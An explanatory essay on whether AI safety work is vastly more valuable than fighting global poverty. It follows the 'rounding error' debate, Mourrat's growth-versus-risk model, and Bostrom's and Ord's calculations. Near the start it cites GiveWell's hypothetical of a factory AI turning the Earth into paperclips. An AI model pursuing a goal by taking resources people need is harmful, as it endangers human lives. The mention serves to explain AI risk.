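# Is AI safety vastly more valuable than fighting global poverty? How the question is framed

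## What is being compared when AI safety is set against global poverty?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Much of their attention has gone to AI safety and global poverty. AI safety work is research, policy and engineering meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. Poverty programmes are health, cash or development interventions for very poor people. Effective altruists disagree about how the two compare, and some have held that AI safety work is vastly more valuable.

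The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and GiveDirectly, which works on global poverty, both took part in the effective altruism movement's 2015 conferences. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) describes MIRI as a nonprofit studying a neglected set of problems in theoretical computer science, and GiveDirectly as a service that transfers cash to poor households in East Africa. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, includes a deliberately silly example of the catastrophe that worries AI safety researchers. An AI system managing a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth into paperclips. GiveWell thinks this scenario unlikely, but the underlying worry is that a capable system with a harmless-looking goal could take resources that people need to live.

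The usual example on the poverty side is the bednet, which protects sleeping children from malarial mosquitoes. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* gives GiveWell's estimate of the average cost as $5,500 per life saved, a figure that changes as GiveWell revises its work. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, which is roughly 180 times as much. So the poverty programmes being compared with AI safety are strong competitors, not negligible ones, and have some of the best evidence of any charity.

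### Risk, value and whose lives count

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* opens with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war might need centuries to rebuild, but they could do it, so that war need not be an existential catastrophe. The second war certainly is one, and Parfit thought it many times worse than the first.

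How much worse it is for a war to kill everyone depends on whose lives count. With about eight billion people alive, that war kills some 80 million more than the other. On the present-people view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone does, those extra deaths are more or less the whole difference. The total view holds that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist, so it also counts everyone who would have descended from the other war's survivors. That could be a great many people. In a 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that civilisation is about 10,000 years old and that the Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million to a billion years.

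Most participants in this debate compare gambles with sure things by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A treatment with a one percent chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives, the same as a treatment certain to save ten. Few people object to the rule in cases like this, but objections are more common when the probability is tiny and the whole future is at stake.

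### From "rounding error" to "virtually infinitely preferred"

The phrase that made the comparison notorious, "rounding error", comes from Dylan Matthews's Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews was reporting on Effective Altruism Global, a conference held at a Google campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015. He wrote that a movement which began with global poverty was turning to computer science research that might forestall an AI apocalypse, and that "multiple attendees" had told him global poverty was a "rounding error" compared to that. He did not name the attendees in that sentence, and "rounding error" was the only part of their remarks he put in quotation marks. By 12 August, Boing Boing (2015) had attributed the view of these attendees to the whole movement, writing that effective altruism had apparently determined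 AI to be far more important than any other humanitarian effort.

The remark rests on some arithmetic, which Matthews also reported. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will reach some 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a far larger estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that 10^52 lives of a hundred years each could lie ahead if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers. Bostrom then allows this estimate only a one percent chance of being correct.

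That concession leaves 10^50 expected lives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion therefore saves 10^32 lives in expectation, while only about 10^10 people are alive today. The project would save more lives in expectation than rescuing every living person if it lowered the chance by more than one part in 10^40, an effect too small for anyone to measure. Philanthropy Daily (2015) quotes Matthews's explanation that this reasoning is behind the "rounding error" line. As excerpted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he describes attendees who granted that the chance of reducing AI risk might be very small but insisted that the effort "still trumps global poverty", and he objects that the same logic could defend just about anything.

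Other effective altruists objected too. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has a section headed "Global Poverty is Not a Rounding Error". They described the people focused on AI as a minority and wrote that "dismissing the suffering of those living in poverty is not defensible." At the same conference, Jeff Kaufman gave a talk, which he wrote up as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), arguing that effective altruists should put poverty first. Hutchinson and her colleague argued both that helping people now matters in itself and that healthier people become better educated and more productive, which stimulates developing economies and permanently raises living standards. The second argument treats poverty programmes as a source of economic growth, a role that became contentious four years later.

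In academic philosophy the claim has a more careful form. Thorstad writes that people frequently hold existential risk work to be "astronomically more valuable" than tackling poverty, inequality, global health or racial injustice, citing Bostrom and Ord. He then defines the astronomical value thesis as the claim that "the best available options for reducing existential risk today have astronomical value." This definition doesn't mention poverty, so comparing the two causes also requires an estimate of the value of fighting poverty. Thorstad disputes the thesis. He mainly argues that, across a range of assumptions, a high level of existential risk weakens the case for reducing it, although people usually think it strengthens that case.

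The third phrasing comes from *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, a November 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Jc Mourrat, a research mathematician. Mourrat examines the position that causes such as AI safety "should be virtually infinitely preferred" to causes such as global poverty. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had recently changed its advice, and he read the new version as strongly favouring careers that reduce existential risk over careers in, say, improving health in poor countries. He wanted to be sure he understood and agreed with this advice before passing it on. He concluded "I still don't understand it" and offered the post as a request for clarification.

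Mourrat also gave a reason for being wary of the priority that effective altruists give to AI safety. A mathematician is well placed to help if the best cause is AI safety, but not if it is distributing bednets. Mourrat thought it was a warning sign that many effective altruists had reached a conclusion that favors work they enjoy. Matthews had made the same complaint less kindly, writing that computer science majors had convinced each other to save the world by doing computer science.

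### Three strengths of the claim

These phrasings differ in strength. The mildest is that AI safety work, or existential risk reduction generally, is more valuable than fighting poverty. Ord held a position close to this in 2017, when he argued that working for a good long-term future is likely the best way to improve the world. Max Daniel, commenting on Mourrat's post, tentatively agreed that most people can usually do the most good by reducing specific existential risks, but added that this was "not at all obvious or settled". Someone who holds this view could think the margin is narrow and change their mind if a poverty programme turned out to be twice as good as expected.

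A bolder claim is that the work is vastly more valuable, by factors of thousands or millions or more. Thorstad attributes this claim to Bostrom and to Ord's later writing, and the attendees who spoke of a rounding error evidently meant at least as much. The ratio is still finite, and in principle someone could calculate it. Wiblin, who worked at 80,000 Hours, insisted in the discussion under Mourrat's post that safety is never infinitely preferable to speeding things up, because the part of the universe that humanity could reach shrinks by about a billionth every year, so any delay loses some of it. He did think safety substantially more attractive.

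Mourrat replied that by "virtually infinitely" he meant a preference so strong that people consider any actual estimate unnecessary. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it is hard to find anyone who makes it as their own view. Mourrat quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, on "numerous people" who argue that "any imaginable probability of success" makes charities working against extinction the best ones to support, but Karnofsky was describing other people's view. Matthews was likewise reporting what he had heard. For a written source, Mourrat relies on an 80,000 Hours article that calls shifting everything forward in time "essentially morally neutral". If faster progress is worth nothing, then any reduction in risk is worth more, and no estimate is needed. His inference is reasonable as far as it goes, but the quoted sentence is about speeding up the future and does not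 mention poverty.

### Causes, dollars, careers and projects

The comparison is also ambiguous because it may be between whole causes, the next dollar given to each, a career in each, or the best project in each, and the answers can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the first $100 million spent on AI safety does 20 units of good per dollar and every later dollar does 2, while poverty programmes do 5 units per dollar throughout. Someone dividing up all the world's charity should fund AI safety first, while a donor who arrives after the $100 million has been spent should give to poverty programmes, even though the two agree on all the facts.

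A commenter on Hutchinson's reply made much the same point. The commenter wrote that many people would not give their own next donation to an AI charity but would still want some money to go to AI safety if they were distributing all the funding in the world, a view that people overlook when they talk about "the single best cause."

The philosophers usually state which comparison they intend. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), argues that an action's effects on the far future matter most, and makes the case separately for an individual spending money and an individual choosing a career. In an earlier draft, the spender is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 and no prior attachment to any cause, who is deciding where the next dollar should go. Choosing a career is different because it depends on what the person is good at, and Mourrat notes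 that AI safety is extremely competitive and demands a lot of expertise. Thorstad's thesis covers only the best available options, so it could be true even if a typical AI safety project did less good than a typical delivery of bednets.

Mourrat's post moves between these. It began with a worry about careers, and its abstract compares whole cause areas. In its central model, imaginary characters spend 0.1 percent of world GDP all at once, which one commenter put at about $80 billion.

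### Daniel's reframing

That model compares raising the value being created in the world by one percent with cutting the chance of extinction a century from now from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, so its options are not AI safety and poverty relief either. By the end of the post, Mourrat describes his subject as existential risk reduction against interventions that "accelerate growth". This comparison includes poverty relief only if accelerating growth is assumed to consist of helping the poor.

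Daniel called the post excellent and said he sympathised with its author's confusion, but thought the opening question was "somewhat misleading". He wrote that most of the discussion is about whether speeding up growth or reducing the risk of growth stopping does more for the long-term future. AI safety is a good example of reducing that risk. He suspected that most poverty programmes are poor examples of speeding up growth, since it would be surprising if interventions chosen for their short-term benefits were also the best for long-run growth. Someone who wanted faster growth above all would more likely fund research in a fast-moving field or push for better research and economic policy. Daniel offered this as a presumption that evidence could overturn. After some discussion, Mourrat found the point reasonable and said he would like to see more research into what optimising for long-term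 growth would involve.

Longtermist writers treat speeding up progress and mitigating extinction risk as distinct aims. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a forum post about Greaves and MacAskill's paper, lists them as separate ways to influence the far future. It includes speeding up progress only on the condition that the value created in each period does not plateau at a modest level.

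If Daniel is right, his correction helps the case for AI safety more than the case for fighting poverty. If faster growth turns out to be more valuable than lower risk, the case for bednets and cash transfers gains little, because the money should go to whatever speeds growth most. If lower risk is more valuable, anyone who judges actions mainly by their long-run effects has a reason to rank AI safety above poverty programmes too, unless those programmes improve the distant future by some route other than growth. But Daniel's question leaves out the benefit of saving a child from malaria this year, and how much that benefit weighs against the rest depends on which of the three claims about AI safety is true.

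## Why does the answer change when the choice is faster growth or a lower risk of growth stopping?

Daniel's question compares growth interventions, which make the world richer or more advanced sooner, with lowering the stopping risk. The stopping risk is the chance that growth ends for good, through extinction or a collapse without recovery. *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. In it, two characters, Alice and Bob, choose opposite actions only because they disagree about how the value created each year will change over the very long run.

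Both believe that all sentient life has a 10 percent chance of going extinct exactly 100 years from now, faces no other extinction risk, and will inevitably end in 100 billion years. They can spend their 0.1 percent of world GDP on the growth intervention, which immediately raises value by 1 percent, or on the "existential" intervention, which cuts the extinction risk to 9.9 percent. Mourrat stipulates that these shared beliefs are correct.

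The existential intervention is easier to evaluate because it is worth the same to both of them. Let V be the value of the whole future if humanity gets past the danger. The next 100 years are a negligible part of V, so the expected value of the future is 0.9V if nobody intervenes and 0.901V if the risk falls from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The intervention therefore raises the expected value by 0.001/0.9, or about 0.11 percent.

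### Alice and exponential growth

Alice holds the exponential view, which says that the value created each year grows by a steady percentage until the end. If growth is 3 percent and the world creates 100 units of value this year, she expects 103 next year and 106.09 the year after. The growth intervention raises these figures to 101, 104.03 and 107.15. Each year's value is a fixed multiple of the previous year's, so every later year is also 1 percent better, and so is the total. A gain of 1 percent is nine times a gain of 0.11 percent, so Alice chooses growth.

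Mourrat derives a rule of thumb from her case: if one option raises value by x percent and the other lowers the chance of extinction by y percentage points, growth is the better choice when x is greater than y. (Strictly, y should first be divided by the chance of surviving without the intervention, which is 0.9 here.) The rule depends on the size of each effect, not on the length of the future. Alice would be indifferent if the existential intervention cut the risk to 9.1 percent.

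Her ninefold margin therefore depends on numbers that Mourrat chose for illustration, and the growth number looks generous. According to the discussion under his post, a one-time outlay of 0.1 percent of GDP that permanently raised GDP by 1 percent would repay its cost about 1,000 times over within a century. Another suggestion there is that spending $3 billion on AI safety might lower total existential risk by one percentage point. If so, Alice should fund AI safety, which would add 1.1 percent to the future for $3 billion, while the growth intervention would add 1 percent for about $80 billion.

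Alice's argument also depends on the 1 percent lead lasting for 100 billion years. A commenter doubted that it would, giving the example of self-replicating probes launched to settle the universe. The commenter argued that faster growth today would not make the probes work any better and would, at best, let them leave slightly sooner. Alice and Bob disagree about how much a slightly earlier start matters.

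### Bob and the plateau

Bob holds the plateau view. He thinks the future will be very long, and that the value created each year will stop growing exponentially early in that future. He expects people to discover every possible technology fairly quickly, along with the best way to arrange matter. After that, they can only spread through space and repeat the arrangement.

A world growing at 3 percent a year takes about four months to become 1 percent better (the logarithm of 1.01 divided by the logarithm of 1.03 is 0.34 years), so the growth intervention puts the world about four months ahead, and it reaches the plateau that much earlier. Once there, it creates the same value each year as it would have without the head start, so Bob's whole gain is about four extra months on the plateau before the fixed end.

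Four months is 3.4 parts per trillion of 100 billion years. The cut in extinction risk is still worth 0.11 percent, or about 1.1 billion parts per trillion, so Bob finds the existential intervention about 330 million times better.

Mourrat's plateau doesn't have to be flat. Nobody can settle space faster than light, so the volume that humanity fills can grow at most with the cube of time, and he lets value grow in the same way. Its growth rate is then 3/t, which falls towards zero. Writing s for the head start and T for the length of the future, he finds that the gain is roughly sT³ out of a total of the order of T⁴. The exact total is T⁴/4, so the gain is 4s/T of the total, four times the fraction on a flat plateau. Bob's factor falls to about 80 million, and his choice stays the same. One commenter complained that "plateau" suggests something too flat, since the argument only requires growth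 to be slower than exponential. Mourrat agreed that the name was not very accurate.

### What a shrinking universe adds

Bob's calculation leaves out one loss from delay, the shrinking of the reachable universe, which Wiblin estimated at about a billionth a year. If a four-month head start means setting out four months earlier, it saves a third of a billionth of everything humanity could reach. That is about 100 times the gain Bob counted, and it cuts his factor from 330 million to a little over 3 million.

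Wiblin's figure is probably too high. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light-years away, as measured today. Beyond that, space is expanding too fast for the signal ever to arrive. A signal sent a year later would reach one light-year less far on the same scale. Reducing a sphere's radius by a tiny fraction reduces its volume by about three times that fraction, so the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives nearly the same figure, one part in five billion, and calls the loss "rather slow". At that rate, Bob's factor is about 16 million.

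These distances depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this model is not settled science and that the limits may not apply if the expansion doesn't accelerate. Bob would then have less reason to hurry, and his factor would move back towards 330 million.

The margin of millions to one is finite, so a small enough reduction in extinction risk would be worth less than a four-month head start, even by Bob's reckoning. With Ord's rate, the two options would tie if the existential intervention lowered the chance of extinction by about six parts in 100 billion.

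### Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay

Bostrom (2003) compared speed with safety in *Astronomical Waste*, 16 years before Mourrat did, and began with an apparent argument for speed. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every moment before humanity settles other star systems wastes resources that could have supported good lives.

Bostrom estimated the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10^13 stars. He used estimates that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives, which he gives as about 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible, he repeated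 the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still got more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom thought that making sure we eventually settle space matters far more than settling it sooner, even though the argument so far suggests that bringing settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what we would lose by never settling space at all. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

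The figure follows from the length of the future. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and galaxies last longer than a billion years. In Mourrat's model, where the future lasts 100 billion years, one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of about a billion years. The enormous number of lives at stake doesn't affect this trade-off, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally.

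The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste compares the expected losses from delay and from existential catastrophe over a single decade. Failing to use the universe's resources well for ten years loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. The entry's rough reason for expecting the loss from delay to be small is that the universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were now decaying by much more than one part in 10 billion a year.

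Bostrom's figures don't support his claim that an action with "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement matters more for that effect than for its effect on timing. If lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, then settling a year sooner is worth as much as lowering the risk by one in a billion. An action that brought settlement forward by a year and lowered the risk by one in ten billion would therefore do most of its good through speed. Real actions like that are hard to think of, since anything big enough to move the date by a year would probably change the risk by much more than one in a billion, for better or worse. Still, his argument supports giving risk far more weight than speed, not ignoring speed, so someone has to estimate an action's effects on both. Bostrom did not estimate how much safety or speed a given sum of money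 would buy.

### Ord's formula for any future

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, compares speed and safety without choosing a shape for the future in advance. He draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value created per year up the side. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If humanity has T years left (Ord writes this as τ) and the average year has value v̄, the total is:

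V = v̄ × T

This requires that we can measure value at each time and add it up. The total view meets this requirement, and so do some versions of the present-people view. The requirement isn't met if we judge outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live, because then we can't give each year a separate value. Ord also doesn't discount later value merely for being later.

Ord calls a shift of the whole future to an earlier date an advancement. Alice and Bob's growth intervention is an advancement of four months. Suppose humanity has a fixed end, meaning that it comes on a set date, for instance when the sun burns out. An advancement of d years then skips the next d years, which would have had roughly today's value, v(0), and adds d years just before the end at the final value, v(T). The years in between still happen, only sooner. The gain is therefore:

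gain from an advancement ≈ (v(T) − v(0)) × d

The approximation is good for small shifts. If value changes by less than 5 percent a year, the two estimated areas are right to within 5 percent for advancements of up to a year. Peaks and slumps in the middle of the curve don't affect the result, and the length of the future matters only in that a longer future may reach a higher final value. The formula assumes that the end date stays fixed, because if faster progress brings the end forward too, there are no extra years to gain.

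For existential risk, Ord makes the simplifying assumption that the catastrophe would happen right away and leave nothing of value. If an action raises the chance of survival by a proportion r, it multiplies the whole area under the curve. A rise from 80 to 81 percent, for example, makes r equal to 0.0125. The gain is:

gain from lower risk = r × v̄ × T

William MacAskill, in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, objected that this treats existential risk as the same thing as extinction risk, when humanity could survive and still lose most of its potential. He prefers to separate actions that make the future longer from actions that make the average year better, because a longer future isn't better if it is bad on balance. If the future is good, the objection barely changes the comparison with growth. By Ord's reckoning, if a catastrophe left a tenth of the value intact, preventing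 it would be worth only a tenth less than his formula gives.

Setting the two gains against each other and dividing by the total value gives the break-even condition. An advancement is better than lowering the risk when:

(d / T) × (v(T) − v(0)) / v̄ > r

If humanity spends nearly all its time on a high plateau, the final year is about as good as the average year, and today's value is tiny by comparison. The second fraction is then close to 1 and the condition becomes d/T > r, so the advancement has to be a larger fraction of humanity's future than the proportional rise in its chance of survival. In Ord's example, that future lasts a million years, a typical lifespan for a species. Advancing progress by a year would then be about as valuable as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million, and he thinks the improvement in survival "seems much more achievable."

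That is a judgment about what people can do, not a result of the formula, but Ord offers some support for it. He suggests that advancing everything by a year might take something like a year's work from every living person. If costs are proportional, the 0.1 percent of world GDP that Alice and Bob have to spend would buy an advance of about nine hours. Nine hours is worth one part in a billion of a million-year future, so a safety project with the same budget would do worse only if it had almost no effect.

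The exponential view gives a different answer because the second fraction is much larger. At 3 percent growth for 100 billion years, the final year is about three billion times as valuable as the average one. It contains around 3 percent of all the value humanity will ever create, so an extra third of a year at the end is worth about 1 percent of that total. Bob's final year is only one hundred-billionth of the total. The table shows how this affects the value of the four-month head start in a future of 100 billion years, ignoring the shrinking universe.

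| How value changes | Share of all value in the final year | Gain from a four-month head start | Gain from cutting risk to 9.9% | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year to the end | About 3% | About 1% | 0.11% | Growth, by 9 times |
| Grows with the cube of time | 4 parts in 100 billion | 13 parts in a trillion | 0.11% | Lower risk, by about 80 million times |
| Flat plateau | 1 part in 100 billion | 3.4 parts in a trillion | 0.11% | Lower risk, by about 330 million times |

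Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially for so long. Even if it can, an advancement is worth more than lower risk only if it is long enough. At 3 percent growth, it must be about two weeks long to match a 0.11 percent gain from lower risk. Ord expects real advancements to be "more like days than years", even when someone finds an unusually good opportunity. If he is right about that, Alice, too, might have to choose the existential intervention.

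An advancement could also be especially valuable if value rose to a high, narrow peak and then fell. The gain would be greatest if the advancement lasted until the peak and then disappeared, because it would add time at the highest level without changing the decline. Ord thinks the peak would have to be extreme for this to be worth more than lowering the risk.

### Permanent speed-ups

So far growth has meant a head start of fixed length. Ord also considers a speed-up, which makes progress permanently faster. With a speed-up of 1 percent, humanity would achieve in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead keeps lengthening, so a speed-up can be worth far more than an advancement. If k is the factor by which progress accelerates (1.01 in this example) and the end is fixed, then:

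gain from a speed-up ≈ (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × T

This gain does grow with the length of the future. If value grows with the cube of time, the final year is four times as good as the average year. A 1 percent speed-up then adds about 3 percent to the value of the whole future, roughly 27 times the gain from Alice and Bob's existential intervention. If value plateaus instead, the speed-up adds almost nothing, because the final year is no better than the average one.

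But value grows cubically in Bob's model because settlers are spreading through space at close to the speed of light. Speeding up that stage by 1 percent would mean spreading 1 percent faster, which is impossible if they are already travelling at the speed of light.

More generally, Ord suspects that most speed-ups would have happened anyway. If someone invents a better way of doing research that someone else would have invented 20 years later, the first inventor has not permanently changed the speed of progress. The invention is an advancement, because the world has the benefit for 20 extra years and then continues on the path it would have taken, only further along. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably like this, since farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would have happened if it had not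 started as it did. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up, because it was invented only once.

This doubt applies less to preventing extinction. If one person fails to make a discovery, someone else can still make it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction 20 years afterwards.

Other permanent changes might pass the same test. Ord calls a change an "enhancement" if it makes every future moment better by the same proportion. An enhancement multiplies the area under the curve, just as lowering the risk does. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that saving lives could have this kind of effect. In some standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, not on the size of the economy. Suppose a war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its capital (factories,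 buildings and machines). Each survivor would have as much capital as before, so families would stay the same size and the population would permanently be half of what it would have been.

Saving lives while adding capital in proportion would work the same way in reverse. Alexandrie and Eden combine bednet donations, at about $5,000 per life saved, with a $40,000 transfer of capital to each person saved. Using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^24 future lives, they calculate that each $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives in the long run. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for spending on biosecurity.

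They don't recommend the scheme, and they offer the calculation only to show that preventing extinction may not be the only intervention with such large long-run effects. The calculation assumes that people will go on choosing family sizes in the same way indefinitely. If land or energy eventually limits the population, it will reach the same ceiling with or without the extra lives, and the gain will not be permanent.

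## Can the value of the future keep growing exponentially?

Alice and Bob make opposite choices because she expects the value created each year to grow by a steady percentage until the end, and he doesn't. Bob's choice can be the better one even if growth stops only a few hundred years before the end. Suppose value grows at 3 percent a year for almost all of the 100 billion years, then stays level for the last L years. A four-month head start adds about a third of a year of value at the final level. The last L years are worth L years at that level, and all the years before them add up to only about 34 more, because most of them are negligible by comparison. The head start is therefore worth 0.34/(L + 34) of the total. Once L is more than about 270 years, that is less than the 0.11 percent that the existential intervention adds.

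So Alice needs value to keep growing exponentially until the last three centuries or so of the future, not just for most of it.

### How long 3 percent growth could last

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* suggests that growth at anything like today's rate will run into trouble within 10,000 years. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year, his guess for the most developed economies. The world economy then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He assumes that nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even if all its mass is hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's world economy. At Alice's 3 percent, the same point arrives after about 5,500 years, less than a ten-millionth of the future she has in mind.

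A mistake about the number of atoms would barely change the date. At 3 percent a year, the economy grows tenfold every 78 years, so a trillion times as many atoms would delay the date by only about 930 years. Energy may run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Spreading through space wouldn't let exponential growth continue indefinitely either. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out that the speed of light limits expansion to cubic growth, which any exponential eventually overtakes. In one extremely generous case they consider, people instantly turn the mass of the Milky Way into about 4 × 10^40 human beings, each of whom produces as much every year as the world economy does now. Over 100,000 years, that would be a return of only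 about 0.1 percent a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10^100 dollars' worth a year, the return would be 0.3 percent. Growth of 2 percent a year over the same period would multiply output by 10^860.

Even cubic growth must level off if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because settlers can then reach only a finite amount of matter. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models one future in which people settle space and value grows with the cube of time, and another in which they stay on Earth and growth ends. Bob would prefer the existential intervention in either future.

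Our physics could be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they can't refute this objection, but they note that past revolutions in physics have tended to add limits, such as the maximum speed in Einstein's mechanics that Newton's lacked. One commenter on *The upper limit of value*, a forum post about their paper, still put the chance that we misunderstand this part of physics above 0.1 percent. Bostrom has wondered whether unfamiliar physics might allow a cascade of "baby universes" full of happy inhabitants. How much weight such small chances deserve depends on how one should choose between models.

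### Can people keep finding better uses for the same matter?

Value can grow without using more matter, as when a better song replaces a worse one. Mourrat's main argument against a plateau is that there is enormous room for this kind of improvement.

In *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, Mourrat estimates that the Earth contains about 10^50 atoms. If people could change the Earth only by deleting some atoms and leaving the rest in place, there would be 2^(10^50) possible patterns, because each atom either stays or goes. Writing that number out would take about a third as many digits as there are atoms on Earth. The estimate is low because people could also move atoms, split them, or use matter from elsewhere. Mourrat imagines a civilisation devoted to a coordinated dance that is wider than the solar system and lasts for millions of years. Its members might settle some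 of space but find more value in improving the choreography.

He also doubts that there is one best arrangement of matter to copy everywhere. He would rather watch a film than stare at a single frame for two hours, so the value of a moment may depend on what comes before and after it. This is a fair objection to the idea of an unchanging optimum, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that each hour will keep getting better than the last.

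There are enough patterns for value to grow by 3 percent a year for 100 billion years. That would multiply value by a number with about 1.3 billion digits, which is tiny next to 2^(10^50). Sandberg and Manheim's limit on economic growth would rule this out, but their much looser limit on value in the broader sense would not. They argue that value must be finite because a finite region can be in only finitely many states, but by their estimate the largest number that the Milky Way could store has 3 × 10^133 digits. So showing that value is finite doesn't refute Alice. Bob also has to claim that the value people can get from a given amount of matter is much smaller than the number of ways to arrange it.

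That claim is plausible, because we can infer very little about the value of the best arrangement from the number of possible ones. Doubling the length of a novel squares the number of possible texts, but nobody expects the best novel to improve by anything like as much. A commenter made this criticism of Mourrat, calling the connection between the number of patterns and their value "tenuous". Mourrat himself says he finds it very difficult to decide how much value exploring the patterns would add.

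Most combinations may add nothing. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) counts 65,157,341 combinations of up to five cooking ingredients, of which only 9,839 increased the number of things cooks could make. The proportion varies a lot between fields, and was 44 percent for combinations of drugs.

How quickly the best discovery improves depends on how rare very good patterns are. Suppose people try patterns at random and the patterns' quality follows a bell curve. The best of a million tries will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of a trillion only about 7.1. If good patterns are less rare, so that a pattern twice as good is always a quarter as common, the quality of the best one found grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tries. A million times as many tries then gives a result 1,000 times as good.

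Even this wouldn't give Alice exponential growth. The matter available for running trials grows at most with the cube of time, so the total number of trials grows at most with the fourth power of time, and the square root of that number grows at most with the square of time. For exponential growth, she needs people to get exponentially better at knowing which patterns to skip.

People do skip most possibilities. One commenter said that someone who dislikes brussels sprouts needn't try them again with a few atoms moved, and that a civilisation could test a one-year dance before attempting one lasting millions of years. But the commenter drew the opposite conclusion to Mourrat's, and expected a superintelligent AI running such experiments to reach diminishing returns within about a thousand years.

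Some economic theory is more encouraging for Alice. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) describes an economy in which people make new goods by modifying or combining old ones, and each valuable addition raises GDP. More goods allow more combinations, so growth speeds up instead of settling at a steady rate. The model reproduces the long flat stretch of economic history and the sudden rise that followed. Mourrat also sees no obstacle in physics to a growth rate that keeps rising for 100 billion years. However, even if combining goods could explain the Industrial Revolution, people might still run out of valuable combinations over a far longer period. Bob also expects growth to accelerate before it stops.

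Wiblin thought it almost certain that improvements would slow towards zero once people had spent billions of years looking for them. The discussion under Mourrat's post uses the example of a drinking glass. There are countless ways to arrange matter into one, but we are already most of the way to the best glass for humans, and a galaxy's resources and a trillion more years wouldn't improve it much. Mourrat replied that through most of history people couldn't imagine how later generations would improve on what they did, so our failure to imagine endless improvement is weak evidence that it won't happen.

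The glass is also an easy case for Bob because its purpose stays the same. But people would come to value Mourrat's cosmic dance for new reasons, and nobody can say in advance how good such things might be.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, addresses this difficulty by making extremely generous assumptions. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world economy's current annual output. A "perfect year" made up of such seconds is worth about 300 million times as much. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of these people would need to have a year some 20 billion times better than perfect.

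Karnofsky says that this isn't a mathematical proof, and that an experience of such value is conceivable. He argues that steady growth is only a couple of centuries old, which gives us little reason to expect it to last another 10,000 years. He thinks it more likely that people who understood how to create so much value would soon approach the limits of what is possible. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2 percent growth for 8,200 years "seems unfeasibly high".

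### From output to well-being

So far, "value" has roughly meant output. But an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and many people would say that well-being rises with the logarithm of GDP. In that case, every tenfold increase in GDP adds the same amount of value, however rich the world already is. If GDP grows at a steady rate, value then rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. One commenter observed that, on this view, Mourrat's plateau has already begun.

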